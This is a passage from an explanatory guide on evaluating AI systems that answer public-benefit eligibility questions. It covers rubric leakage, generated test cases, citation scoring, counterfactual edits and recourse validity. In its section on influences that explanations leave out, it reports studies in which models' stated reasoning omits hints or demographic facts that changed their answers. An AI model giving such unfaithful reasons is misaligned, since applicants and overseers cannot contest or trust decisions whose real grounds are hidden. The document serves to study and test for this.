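The best model in June, Claude Opus 4.8, met 68.1% of the criteria with both conversation and web search. By 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 76.93%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.90% and a model called Wonder Full with 73.75%. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 scored 70.64%. Claude Opus 5 still missed almost a quarter of the criteria, though a missed criterion can be an omission rather than a false statement.

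### When the simulated client knows the rubric

The measured gain from conversation may be too large. Vals AI published a sample conversation in which a client asks how long SNAP benefits stay on a card in Missouri after eligibility ends. The notes for the model that played the client should contain facts such as the balance and the date of the last purchase, but they read more like a marking scheme. One is to "mention notice period before benefits are expunged" (removed from the card), and another is to warn against building up a large balance. The last gives the answer, which is that Missouri removes benefits 274 days after issue, whether or not the client uses the card. There are five notes, and the conversation passed three of five checks, so the notes may well be the rubric or a close copy.

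That is an inference from one sample, and the conversation shows less of a problem than the notes do. The simulated client never told the model Missouri's rule, and it mostly asked about things the model had already brought up, including the 30-day notice. But it pressed the model on which rule Missouri uses and how the notice would arrive, and both questions are close to points in the client's notes. An ordinary client might have stopped after the first reply.

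The model asked the client nothing, so anything the conversation added in this case came from the client's questions. That differs from Vals AI's explanation that models do better by interviewing people as a caseworker would. Vals AI chose GPT-5.5 for the client because it followed its persona instructions 99.89% of the time, but a client that follows its instructions can still reveal the rubric if they contain it. A rerun with notes that list only the client's circumstances would show how much of the 24.5 points remains. Anyone writing new cases can avoid the problem by keeping the facts and the rubric in separate files and showing the simulated client only the facts.

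Expert rubrics pose another difficulty, because an expert may know things from practice that no public page contains. In the Missouri sample, the model searched for the state's rule, reported that it couldn't find it, and advised the client to plan for the stricter possibility. If one of the checks required the model to name that rule, it lost a mark for a sensible response to the sources it had. When a rubric relies on unpublished knowledge, the tester should either add that knowledge to the rule corpus or write a reference answer that accepts a clear statement of doubt.

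### Turning the rules into a program

The heating grant is simple enough to put into a few lines of code:

```python
def decide(income, savings, months, applied):
    savings_limit = 5000 if applied < date(2026, 4, 1) else 6000
    if income >= 20000 or savings >= savings_limit:   # R1, R2
        return "does not qualify"
    if months < 12:                                   # R3, R4
        return "does not meet R3; an officer may waive it"
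    return "qualifies"
```

The program can now supply the reference answer for any set of facts, so the tester can afford to put cases exactly where mistakes are likely. For numerical rules, that is at the limits. Take an applicant who comfortably meets the rules on savings and residence:

| Income | Reference answer | What a wrong answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| £19,999 | Qualifies | The system rounds up to £20,000 |
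| £20,000 | Does not qualify | It reads "below" as "up to" |
| £20,001 | Does not qualify | It treats the limit as approximate |

A test with only the first and last of these would miss a system that misreads "below", which is probably the most common of the three mistakes.

Running every combination produces a lopsided test. Suppose the tester uses those three incomes, six savings figures (each limit and £1 either side), residence of 11, 12 and 13 months, and application dates of 31 March and 1 April 2026. That makes 108 cases. The applicant qualifies in only ten of them, and the outcome depends on an officer in five. In the other 93 the applicant does not qualify, so a system that turned everyone down would score 86%.

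It is better to start from an applicant who passes every rule and vary one rule at a time. This gives 18 cases: three on income, three on residence and twelve on savings and date. Eight of the applicants qualify, nine don't, and one is referred to an officer. The savings cases also show when a system uses the wrong version of R2, because the correct answer for savings of £5,000, £5,001 or £5,999 depends on which of the two dates applies.

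*OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a much harder body of law. People who file for bankruptcy in the United States can protect some of their property from creditors through exemptions, such as one for up to $4,450 in a motor vehicle. States have their own lists of exemptions, and where a person has lived over the previous 730 days determines which lists apply. Several possessions may qualify for the same limited allowance, which makes the best allocation hard to find.

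The researchers labelled each of more than 500 possessions by hand with every exemption that could cover it under federal law and the laws of five states. They also encoded the exemptions, including caps, limits per item, and pairs that a person can't claim together. To make a case, the software picks a set of possessions, a marital status and a history of residence. It then fills in sentence templates, because the researchers did not trust a language model to write up the facts without altering them. A language model drafted the templates and a legal professional screened them. Finally, a solver searches the lawful allocations of exemptions for the one that leaves the least property exposed, dropping any partial allocation that can no longer beat the best found so far.

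The benchmark has 9,765 cases, and the experts did not have to write an answer to any of them. The bigger advantage is that Servantez and colleagues could add one more former home to a case, leave everything else alone, and see where scores fell, which an overall accuracy figure would not have shown. Of the 13 models they tested, the reasoning models were perfect or nearly so with one home and only slightly worse with two. Adding a fourth home lowered each reasoning model's score by at least 0.145 on a scale from 0 to 1.

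This precision leads testers to concentrate on the easy part of the law. Servantez and colleagues left out provisions that depend on a subjective standard, such as whether an item is "reasonably necessary", and rewrote statutes that relied on outside definitions. In the heating grant, R4 would be the first rule left out. The program above can work out that the decision belongs to an officer, but it cannot determine whether a family emergency counts as exceptional. If the tester drops such rules, the test will contain no cases in which the right response is a referral to someone with discretion.

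Cases at a limit also need exact grading. *OpenExempt* accepts any amount within 5% of the correct one. That may be reasonable for a long calculation, but the same tolerance would pass a reply that gave the R1 income limit as £21,000.

A program also repeats any error in its code across the cases it generates. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) found that in one part of *OpenExempt* the intermediate reference amounts conflict with the final allocations in 33 of 100 records. For the heating grant, a caseworker should work through a few dozen cases by hand before anyone relies on the code. The best test of such a scheme would probably combine the methods, with the program supplying the facts and outcomes, real enquiries supplying the wording, and experts writing the cases on R4.

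### Sampling by frequency and by harm

None of these methods settles how many cases each topic should get. For CitizenQuery-UK, Majithia and colleagues generated nine pairs for each gov.uk page, so a topic with many pages gets many questions even if hardly anyone asks about it. *Public Benefits Bench* leans towards common problems, which is closer to what users meet. But its experts sorted the questions by stage of the benefits process, and of the 230 behind the published scores, they put only 14 in the denial and termination stage and six in the overpayment and fraud stage. Models averaged 41.5% on those six, the lowest figure for any stage, but six questions are too few to conclude much from that score.

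Suppose the council's enquiry log shows 1,000 questions a month, and that its staff have scored how much harm a wrong answer does, with 1 for the mildest. A trial of the system then gives these invented results:

| Topic | Questions a month | Share wrong | Harm of one wrong answer | Total harm a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forms and opening hours | 900 | 2% | 1 | 18 |
| Eligibility | 90 | 20% | 20 | 360 |
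| Reasons for a denial | 10 | 50% | 100 | 500 |

The system is 95.9% accurate when topics are weighted by frequency, but more than half of the harm comes from questions on denials, which make up 1% of the total. A random sample of 100 questions from the log would include about one on denials, so the tester would almost certainly miss this problem.

The remedy is to sample each topic separately, with, say, 30 cases on forms, 40 on eligibility and 30 on denials, and to weight the results by each topic's real frequency when computing an average. The harm scores are judgments, and someone else might score a wrong denial reason at 30 instead of 100, so the council should publish the error rate for each topic next to any weighted total. Vals AI plans something similar for SNAP and wants to classify questions by their stakes. An enquiry log is also biased because it leaves out people who gave up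 before asking.

The tester should also hold some cases back. Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in the text used to train later models, and a supplier can tune its product to them without meaning to cheat. A high score may then mean only that the model has seen the answers. Majithia and colleagues publish three sets of CitizenQuery-UK and keep a fourth private. A council could do the same on a small scale by giving the supplier half of the cases to practise on and keeping the other half for its own test.

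The council should put all the variants of one scenario in the same half, whether practice or private. If the practice half contains Ada with an income of £21,000 and the private half contains her twin with £21,500, the second case is barely private. Executable rules make it easy to produce new cases shortly before a test, but a supplier that has practised on the templates will still find new numbers in familiar sentences fairly easy, so the private half also needs its own wording. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier receives every private question as soon as the test begins, so the contract should bar it from keeping the questions or training on them.

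## Testing whether an explanation rests on the rules and the facts

With reference answers, a tester can quickly see how often a system reaches the right outcome. Its explanations take longer to judge, because a system can turn down the right applicants for the wrong reasons. The tester needs to check whether the rules and the file support the explanation's claims, whether it applies each rule to the right fact, and whether those rules and facts actually produced the answer.

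### Checking claims and citations

Suppose the system sends Ada this letter:

> You do not qualify for the heating grant. Your income is £21,000, but applicants must have an income below £20,000 (R1). You have lived in the area for 14 months, but applicants must have lived there for 24 months (R3).

The tester splits the letter into individual claims, then compares each claim about a rule with the passage the letter cites and each claim about Ada with her file.

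| Claim | Checked against | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Ada does not qualify | R1 and her income | Yes |
| Her income is £21,000 | Her file | Yes |
| Income must be below £20,000 | R1 | Yes |
| She has lived in the area for 14 months | Her file | Yes |
| Applicants need 24 months' residence | R3 | No, R3 requires twelve |

The letter cites R1 and R3, but R1 and R2 decide the case. That gives three scores:

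- claim support = supported claims / all claims = 4/5
- citation precision = cited rules that decide the case / all cited rules = 1/2
- citation recall = deciding rules that the letter cites / all deciding rules = 1/2

Claim support of 4/5 overstates the letter's quality, because the one unsupported claim could lead Ada to wait ten months and apply again. Cutting both claims about residence would raise claim support to 3/3 and citation precision to 1/1. Recall would still be 1/2, because R2 rules her out on its own and the letter never mentions her savings.

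Unlike F1@K, claim support doesn't penalise a correct claim because the reference answer omits it, but the score still depends on how the tester splits the text into claims. If a program merges the two claims about residence into one, the letter has four claims and scores 3/4. The tester should therefore choose one splitting method before comparing systems and use it for all of them.

Citation precision can also mean different things. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, note that most evaluations check whether a cited passage supports the sentence it accompanies. A correct statement in Ada's letter that she meets R3 would pass that check, but citing R3 would lower the letter's precision as defined above. Penalizing the letter for this seems harsh, since Ada might like to know that she meets the rule. The tester can avoid this by counting only the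 rules that a letter presents as reasons for the denial.

Small misstatements of a rule are easy to miss. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false legal citations, uses a language model to plant them. The model might change a legal threshold, make a discretionary rule mandatory, or remove a limit from a court's ruling. In the heating grant, replacing "may" with "must" in R4 would make the waiver sound guaranteed, although an officer is free to refuse it.

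Scoring how closely a whole explanation resembles an expert's, without splitting it first, is unreliable. Shailya and colleagues compared texts using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. A blank explanation scored 0.31 against an expert's sentence about morphine, and a garbled string about chat sessions and software scored 0.88 against advice on pain relief for broken ribs. They therefore multiply the score by a weight based on shared medical terms, which reduces the garbled string's score to zero. A similar weight would do little to catch an error in Ada's case, because "Your savings of £7,500 are below the £6,000 limit" shares every key term with the correct sentence but reverses its meaning.

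### Right decisions with missing clauses

*ScenarioBench* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) scores citations clause by clause. It uses 16 invented scenarios about marketing messages, under rules such as those in Canada's anti-spam law. The system must allow, block, rewrite or escalate each message and list the clauses behind its decision, citing only clauses that its own search has retrieved. Each scenario has a reference list of clauses, and two of the scores, trace completeness and trace correctness, correspond to citation recall and citation precision.

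One scenario is a promotional email with no unsubscribe link. The reference list has three clauses: a rule on identifying the sender, which applies; the unsubscribe rule, which the email violates; and an exception for transactional messages, which does not apply. In a demonstration run, the system correctly decided that the email needed a rewrite but cited only the unsubscribe rule and the exception. It therefore scored 2/3 for completeness and 2/2 for correctness.

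The system made every decision correctly across all 16 scenarios, so a test that scored only decisions would not have shown that its completeness averaged only 0.541. Atf and Lewis then gave it one extra pass to adjust its search and fill gaps, without access to the reference answers. This raised completeness to 1.000 and added about a millisecond.

These figures are weak evidence about language models, because a rule engine made the decisions. The reference answers also came from a rule engine working on the same clauses, so the perfect accuracy is unsurprising. Escalating was the right decision in nine of the 16 scenarios, so a system that always escalated would have scored 56%. The main results give perfect accuracy before the extra pass, but in one worked example the system wrongly blocks the email at that stage. The method is still worth copying, because each clause in the list has a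 role, such as "violated" or "not applicable", so a grader can tell a reason for a denial from a rule that the applicant meets.

### Applying each rule to the right fact

An explanation can misapply a rule even if each of its claims has support. Suppose a letter to Ada reads, "Your income of £21,000 is above the £6,000 limit (R2)." A program might split this into two claims, that her income is £21,000 and that R2 sets a limit of £6,000, and mark both as supported. But R2's limit applies to savings, not income. For each cited rule, the tester has to check that the explanation gives the condition, the matching fact about the person, and the right comparison between them.

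| Sentence in the letter | Result |
|---|---|
| Your savings of £7,500 are above the £6,000 limit (R2). | Pass |
| You do not meet the savings condition (R2). | Too generic: paraphrases the rule and gives no fact |
| Your income of £21,000 is above the £6,000 limit (R2). | Wrong fact for the rule |
| Your savings of £7,500 are above the £5,000 limit (R2). | Wrong limit, unless she applied before 1 April 2026 |

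Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, looked for the same faults by hand. They gave two language models, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o mini, descriptions of court cases from India and the European Court of Human Rights, and asked them to decide whether a given law was relevant to a case and explain why. At least two people scored each explanation in a sample. They gave it 2 if it was clear and specific to the case, 1 if it was acceptable but had a fault such as merely paraphrasing the law, and 0 if it was wrong or unclear.

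One explanation scored 1 because it said the events fell under the ban on torture and degrading treatment but did not name any of them. Another scored 2 because it applied the ban on discrimination to a state-run company's refusal to hire a woman because of her sex. An explanation that named four relatives of an assault victim as his attackers scored 0.

Another explanation scored 0 even though its conclusion was correct. The model concluded that the right to a fair trial was not relevant to a dispute over premium bonds because the right covers only criminal matters, but the right also covers civil ones. A test of outcomes alone would have marked the answer correct, and the same misreading could produce a wrong answer in another civil case.

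For the relevance of the laws, GPT-4o mini averaged 1.85 on the Indian cases and 1.88 on the European ones, and Mistral averaged 1.75 on both. These scores are probably too high, because the raters co-wrote the paper and scored only explanations of correct predictions, which leaves out the answers most likely to come with bad reasons.

The raters gave the same score to 83.7% of explanations, but Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.31. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so the raters would have agreed about 76% of the time by chance. Pawar and colleagues reasonably object that kappa can mislead when almost every score is a 2. But the high overall agreement doesn't show that the raters could reliably tell a 1 from a 2, which is necessary for spotting generic explanations. A council can make this judgment easier by requiring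 each letter to state the applicant's own figure next to the limit.

Some mistakes in applying a rule don't involve numbers. *RFEval* (2026) tests how models respond to flawed reasoning, and its list of legal errors to plant includes ignoring a critical fact and reducing a test with several factors to one. A system would make the second error if it told the applicant with eight months' residence that any family emergency qualifies someone for a waiver.

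### Checking a denial with a solver

Software can do some of this checking when the rules can be written as a program. In their CalFresh study, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla gave the solver the facts of each case, the agency's decision and the agency's stated reason. In one case, San Diego County ended a man's food benefits because his gross income exceeded the limit for a household of one. He earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, a total of $2,678.41 against a limit of $2,082. The solver found no contradiction. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" but kept the same reason, the solver reported a contradiction and traced it to the income rule.

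They reversed the decision in this way for all 50 cases, which gave them 100 to classify. The solver classified 97.7% correctly. It was less exact in identifying the provision at fault, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. According to Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, the provisions it named consistently included the expected one. If the expected provision was always included, an F1 of 0.51 means a precision of about 0.34, so the solver named roughly three provisions for each correct one.

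Every contradictory case in this test has a reason that supports the opposite decision, which a careful reader would notice without a solver. In Ada's letter, the denial is right but one of the reasons is wrong. A solver that checks only for contradictions might well pass it, because R1 already makes her ineligible, so the denial is consistent with the rules, and an invented 24-month requirement need not conflict with any of them. A stricter check would test each reason separately to see whether the council's actual rule and the facts about Ada lead to a denial. R3 and her 14 months' residence do not, so that reason would fail.

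The San Diego notice, as the researchers quote it, contains no figures. They took the man's income from the hearing record, so the solver passed a reason that Pawar and colleagues would probably have scored 1. The record also gives two income limits, $1,354 and $2,082, and he could not tell from the quoted sentence which one the county applied. His income was over both, but someone with an income of $1,700 would need to know which limit applied.

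The researchers acknowledge further limits. Each of their controlled cases rests on a single provision, so Ada's case would not qualify, and their logical rules can't fully capture discretion.

### Changing the case and running it again

These checks compare the letter only with the rules and the facts. To test faithfulness, the tester must change the input and rerun the system.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of unfaithful explanation. An incomplete one omits something that influenced the answer, and an unsound one cites something that did not. In the earlier example, the system applies R3 as a 24-month rule but tells Ada that her income and savings rule her out. The tester can lower her income to £18,000 and her savings to £4,000, so that neither reason holds. If the system still turns her down, its letter left out something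 that influenced the answer. Lowering only her income would not test this, since her savings would still rule her out.

The other edits are easier to read when one rule decides the case. Take a version of Ada with an income of £18,000, savings of £7,500 and 14 months' residence:

| Edit | Correct answer | Correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | Does not qualify | Savings of £7,500 are above the £6,000 limit |
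| Lower her savings to £4,000 | Qualifies | Savings are below the £6,000 limit |
| Remove R2 | Qualifies | No savings limit |
| Raise the limit in R2 to £8,000 | Qualifies | Savings of £7,500 are below the £8,000 limit |
| Lower her income to £17,500 | Does not qualify | Savings, as before |

The answer and the explanation should change together. If the limit rises and the system still turns her down, but its letter correctly states that her savings are below £8,000, R2 did not decide the case. If the answer changes but the letter still cites a £6,000 limit, the system used the new figure and reported the old one. If neither changes, the system has probably ignored the edited rule.

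Raising the limit also helps to show whether a model is using the supplied text or remembering a real scheme's rules, which it may have seen during training. When both lead to the same answer, a right answer does not show which one the model used. With the limit at £8,000, Ada is eligible under the supplied text but not under the remembered limit. Her savings must lie between the two limits for the test to work, because someone with £4,000 would qualify under both and someone with £9,000 under neither.

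The tester should change the limit everywhere it appears, including guidance pages and worked examples, or the rules will contradict each other. The specification should also cover replies that point out the change. A reply that applied £8,000 but warned that the published limit is £6,000 would be sensible in real use, even if the test bars outside knowledge.

Removing information is less reliable than changing it. Pawar and colleagues also built a smaller model that marks the sentences in a case description that most influenced its prediction. When they deleted those sentences, the model dropped its prediction 43.0% of the time on the Indian cases but only 12.2% of the time on the European ones. They suspect this is because the European descriptions are long and repetitive, so the deleted facts still appeared elsewhere in the text. If Ada's savings appear on both her application form and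 her bank statement, the tester has to edit both.

### Comparing edited runs with unedited ones

Some systems give different answers to the same case, as MyCity did, so the tester also has to rerun the original case. If the answer changes in 60% of edited runs and 10% of unedited ones, the edit accounts for only 50 of the 60 percentage points.

Khan and Bhuyan show how misleading the raw figure can be. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, questions with five passages each and required a citation after every sentence. They then copied four words from a sentence in the answer into a passage the model had not cited for that sentence, and asked again. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer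 but cited the summary instead.

The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The unedited rate was zero because the researchers had chosen passages that the model did not cite for those claims. In another version, they pasted the words into a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model had cited that passage somewhere in every unedited answer, and it did so in 79% to 90% of answers after the edit, so the edit lowered the rate.

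*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) reported that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan point out that this paper gave raw rates with no unedited baseline, so its figure is not directly comparable with theirs.

*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) provides the closest evidence on changing the law itself. The researchers tested seven fairly small, openly available models. In one task, they kept the facts of a human rights case but asked about a different article of the European Convention, such as the ban on torture instead of the right to private life. In another, they changed the legal category that a US Supreme Court case might belong to. Across all tasks, the models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of answers, but changing the article or category changed the verdict only 30.0% to 76.7%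 of the time.

The gap is smaller than it looks, because the correct verdict is sometimes the same under both articles. For example, the same treatment of a prisoner can violate both or neither. Sadhu and colleagues recognise this and regard cases where the correct verdicts differ as the cleaner test. In a third task, they replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and kept the surrounding text. The models changed their choice at most 21.7% of the time. They may be right to keep the same choice, just as renaming R2 as R7 should not change the answer in Ada's case. Raising her savings limit to £8,000 avoids this ambiguity, since only one answer is then correct.

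As a baseline, they also reworded the question without changing the article. On one pair of human rights articles, this changed the verdict in 13.8% to 23.3% of cases, compared with 31.0% to 58.6% when they changed the article. So the models did respond to the law, though each rate comes from only about 30 cases.

### What these tests cannot prove

Passing every edit in the table shows that the answer depends on the cited rules and facts in the cases tested, but not how the model reasoned. For example, a system could use one program to decide and another to write the letter. The second program rereads the rules and the file but has no information about how the first reached its decision. If the council raises the limit to £8,000, the decision and the letter will both change, because both programs read the same text. The system could therefore pass every edit even though its letters never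 describe the steps behind its decisions.

Failing this test is more informative than passing it. If Ada's income and savings both drop below the limits and the system still turns her down, her original letter was incomplete, regardless of how the model reached its decision. The tester has to rule out random variation before drawing that conclusion.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit models' explanations of their own answers. One of its concerns is that asking a model to explain itself may change its decision. A tester can measure this by running the same cases with and without a request for reasons. The main test should use the version that matches how the public will use the model, since results from one version may not hold for the other.

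### Influences that explanations leave out

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, but that working may not show what influenced the answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), for example, uses a note that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

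Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this kind of test on 12 openly available reasoning models. When a hint changed a model's answer, its reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Young also reports earlier results of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, both released in early 2025. The rates depend on how researchers classify the text. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

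People who receive a letter may see even fewer acknowledgments than these rates suggest. In a keyword count, Young found them in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers. A council that inspects only the working could conclude that its system discloses what influences it, even if the letters to applicants leave this out, so the test should score the letter as well.

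*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That may be right for a model's reasoning, since no account lists every influence. But it is a weak defence of a denial letter that omits what decided the case, because the applicant then can't contest the decision.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations help predict how they will answer altered questions. But it also reports a serious failure, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 and gave occupation as the main reason. When the researchers changed the person from White and never married to Black and divorced, the model reversed its prediction, although the occupation was the same. Because both facts changed at once, the example can't show which one mattered. A council should therefore also change facts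 that are irrelevant under its rules, such as an applicant's name or marital status, one at a time.

### When past decisions sway the answer

Some systems retrieve past decisions on similar requests to help a model apply the rules consistently. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how these past decisions affect a model's answers. They paraphrased nine public policies on matters such as refunds, warranties and tax penalties, and wrote 65 requests that were close calls. The main model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had been given each request four times and had both approved and denied it.

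For each request, the researchers wrote three near-copies that deserved approval under the rules and three that deserved denial. They showed the model one set of three at a time and varied the recorded decisions. The request itself never changed. The model approved these shares of requests:

| Recorded decisions | Past cases that deserved approval | Past cases that deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
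| All "approve" | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| All "deny" | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by an average of 41.7 points (38.5 in one column and 44.9 in the other). With no decisions shown, changing the facts of the past cases so that they deserved approval instead of denial lowered approval by about 26 points, perhaps because the request looked weaker by comparison. The model approved 55.1% of requests when it saw no past cases, and fewer when it saw past cases, even with correctly recorded decisions.

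In one example, a customer asked for a refund on a game after an update removed its advertised co-op mode. The model approved the refund in none of six attempts when the past cases carried denials, and in all six when the same cases carried approvals. In one approval, the model disclosed the influence by mentioning "similar past cases" in its stated reason, where it also cited the rule on discretionary refunds. But Yao and colleagues measured changes in decisions, so their results do not show how often the model's reasons disclose this influence. Checking whether the refund policy supported the answer would not have revealed the problem, because the rule allows either outcome.

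The recorded decisions had a large effect mainly on close calls with near-identical past cases. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request, changing the recorded decisions moved approval by only 9.0 points, and the margin of error around that figure extended to zero. On requests outside the close-call selection that were also shown with another request's past cases, changing the decisions moved approval by 4.0 points. The effect of the facts did not fade in the same way. On close calls shown with another request's past cases, approval was still 22.3 points lower when those cases deserved approval than when they deserved denial. The researchers wrote the requests, so the size of either effect in a real office's records is unknown.

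As a remedy, Yao and colleagues also had a model decide each past case afresh before the system showed it. When a quarter of the recorded decisions were wrong at random, this cut their planned measure of the resulting shift by an estimated 31% to 50%, short of their target of at least 70%.

In the heating grant, past decisions would matter most for waivers under R4. A tester could take the applicant with eight months' residence and a family emergency, supply three earlier waiver decisions, and ask the system to brief the officer. The tester would then reverse the three outcomes and run the case again. If the briefing now favours the opposite result but still cites only R4 and the emergency, it has left out the influence of the old decisions, which the officer needs to know about.

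## Testing whether an explanation tells people what would change the decision

A letter telling Ada only that her income is over the R1 limit would be true and grounded. But if she cut her hours and applied again, the council would turn her down again because of her savings. Citation recall would show that the letter left out a deciding rule, but such an omission doesn't always matter to the applicant. A tester can find out if it does by checking whether changing the facts the letter cites could have changed the result.

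### Recourse in earlier research

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining an automated decision by stating what would have changed it. They wanted these explanations to help people understand decisions, contest them and alter future ones. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, made the last aim measurable. They defined recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering facts within their control, such as income but not age. Their software either finds the easiest change that works or proves that there is none.

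US lenders already had to give reasons for turning people down. According to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019), lenders' notices list the "principal reasons", in practice no more than four, and may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short. Barocas and colleagues also point out that changing one fact can change another. Someone who takes a better-paid job to meet an income requirement resets their length of employment, which the lender may also count.

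*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues, 2024) measured how often such lists could help. In one set of credit data, 41.0% of the people a simple model turned down could reverse the decision by changing one fact, 36.8% had to change two or more together, and 22.2% could not reverse it. Lenders commonly use a method called SHAP to pick the reasons, but 77.3% of its explanations included no fact that would have reversed the decision if changed alone.

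These were statistical models, which can be hard to search exhaustively. Benefit rules are often simple enough for a program to check every possible change.

### Defining recourse validity

Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, applies the idea to explanations that language models write about decisions made under fixed rules. The definition needs four things:

- D, a program that applies the rules and returns "allow" or "deny"
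- x, the facts of an application that D denies
- G, the facts that make up the request itself
- C, the facts that the explanation cites as reasons

Let Δ be the facts in C that are not in G. The explanation has recourse validity if D(y) = allow for some set of facts y that matches x on everything outside Δ. To check this, the tester holds fixed the request and every fact the explanation didn't cite, then tries every possible combination of values for the facts in Δ. The explanation passes if any combination gets an approval.

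The request has to stay the same because people can often get approved by asking for something else. If the US government refuses a student a Pell Grant, she might qualify for different student aid, but she still wouldn't know how to get the grant.

### Why one true reason can fail

A reason is a set of facts that guarantees a denial whatever the other facts are, and that would no longer guarantee it if any fact were removed from the set. Ada's denial has two reasons, each a single fact: her income and her savings. An explanation has recourse validity exactly when it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason.

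To see why, suppose first that the letter cites no facts from one of the reasons. Ada's letter, for example, cites only her income and misses the reason {savings}. The test then holds her savings at £7,500, which forces a denial at any income, so no change to her income can reverse the decision.

Now suppose that no change to the cited facts would reverse the denial. The uncited facts are then enough to cause the denial by themselves, so they contain a complete reason from which the letter cites nothing. So if a letter cites something from every reason, some change to the cited facts would reverse the denial. If Ada's letter cites her income and savings, the only uncited facts are her 14 months' residence and her application date. Neither rules her out, and she would qualify with an income of £19,000 and savings of £4,000.

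A reason can also contain more than one fact. Cara, another invented applicant, applied on 20 March 2026 with an income of £21,000, savings of £5,500 and 14 months' residence. Her savings rule her out only because the old £5,000 limit applied that day, so her reasons are {income} and {savings, application date}. A letter that cites only her income and the application date would pass, because she would qualify if she lowered her income and reapplied under the new limit.

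A letter that gives one reason in full therefore passes the test only if that reason shares a fact with every other reason. R1, R2 and R3 concern different facts, so a letter that gives one reason will fail the test whenever an applicant fails two of the three. The council can work this out before it tests any model.

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) had already proved the same link between reasons and changes for machine learning models, and *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) traces it to earlier work by Raymond Reiter. Arunkumar adds the fixed request and claims no new theory.

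### Correct reasons that don't help

Arunkumar turned seven sets of rules into programs. Four sets control access to computer systems, and the others cover SNAP, public housing and federal student aid in the United States. Each set supplied 30 denials with one reason and 30 with several, or 420 cases in total. Twenty language models wrote 141,750 explanations of these denials. The basic prompt included the rules, the request and the decision, and asked for two to four sentences for an audit log. The models therefore only had to explain a decision that was already correct.

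In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets over the $100,000 limit and also owned a home they could live in. Either fact alone made them ineligible. The model Gemma-4-12B cited the right regulation on assets but didn't mention the home.

In six of the seven systems, addressing only one reason would not have changed the decision in at least 95% of the denials with several reasons. In the seventh, a set of example rules for the software site GitHub, the reasons share a fact about the user's role, so addressing any one of them would change the decision.

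Arunkumar then tested whether naming a true reason predicts recourse validity, using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a measure scores a randomly chosen explanation that passes the recourse test higher than a randomly chosen one that fails, with a tie counting as half. A perfect measure scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

For a yes-or-no measure, AUROC is 0.5 + (p − q)/2, where p is the share of passing explanations that name a true reason and q is the share of failing explanations that do. If p is 95% and q is 10%, AUROC is 0.925. If both are 90%, it is 0.5, because naming a true reason no longer separates the two groups.

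For the 11 smaller models, AUROC was 0.93 on denials with one reason and 0.49 on denials with several. On the GitHub rules, where theory predicts that a true reason will help, AUROC was 0.78. Across all 20 models, when a denial had several reasons and the explanation gave at least one of them completely, acting on the explanation would still have left the person ineligible 37% of the time.

*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether models' written reasoning covered all the required grounds for decisions under policies, contracts and other rules. On average across six models, 40.2% of the correct decisions had incomplete grounds. The best of 17 automated evaluators distinguished complete from incomplete grounds with an AUROC of only 0.577. Completeness is a stricter standard than the recourse test in one respect, since Cara's letter would fail it. In Arunkumar's data,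 23% of the explanations that passed the recourse test were incomplete.

### Stronger models and longer lists of reasons

Recourse validity rose with the models' general ability. On denials with several reasons, it was 23% to 70% for the smaller open models, 44% to 97% for four larger open ones, and 92% to 99% for five commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Letting models reason before answering also helped. Four open models scored 40% to 77% with little or no reasoning and 89% to 99% with more.

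The scores fell as the number of independent reasons grew:

| Reasons for the denial | Smaller open models | Same, asked for every rule | Open models with reasoning | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
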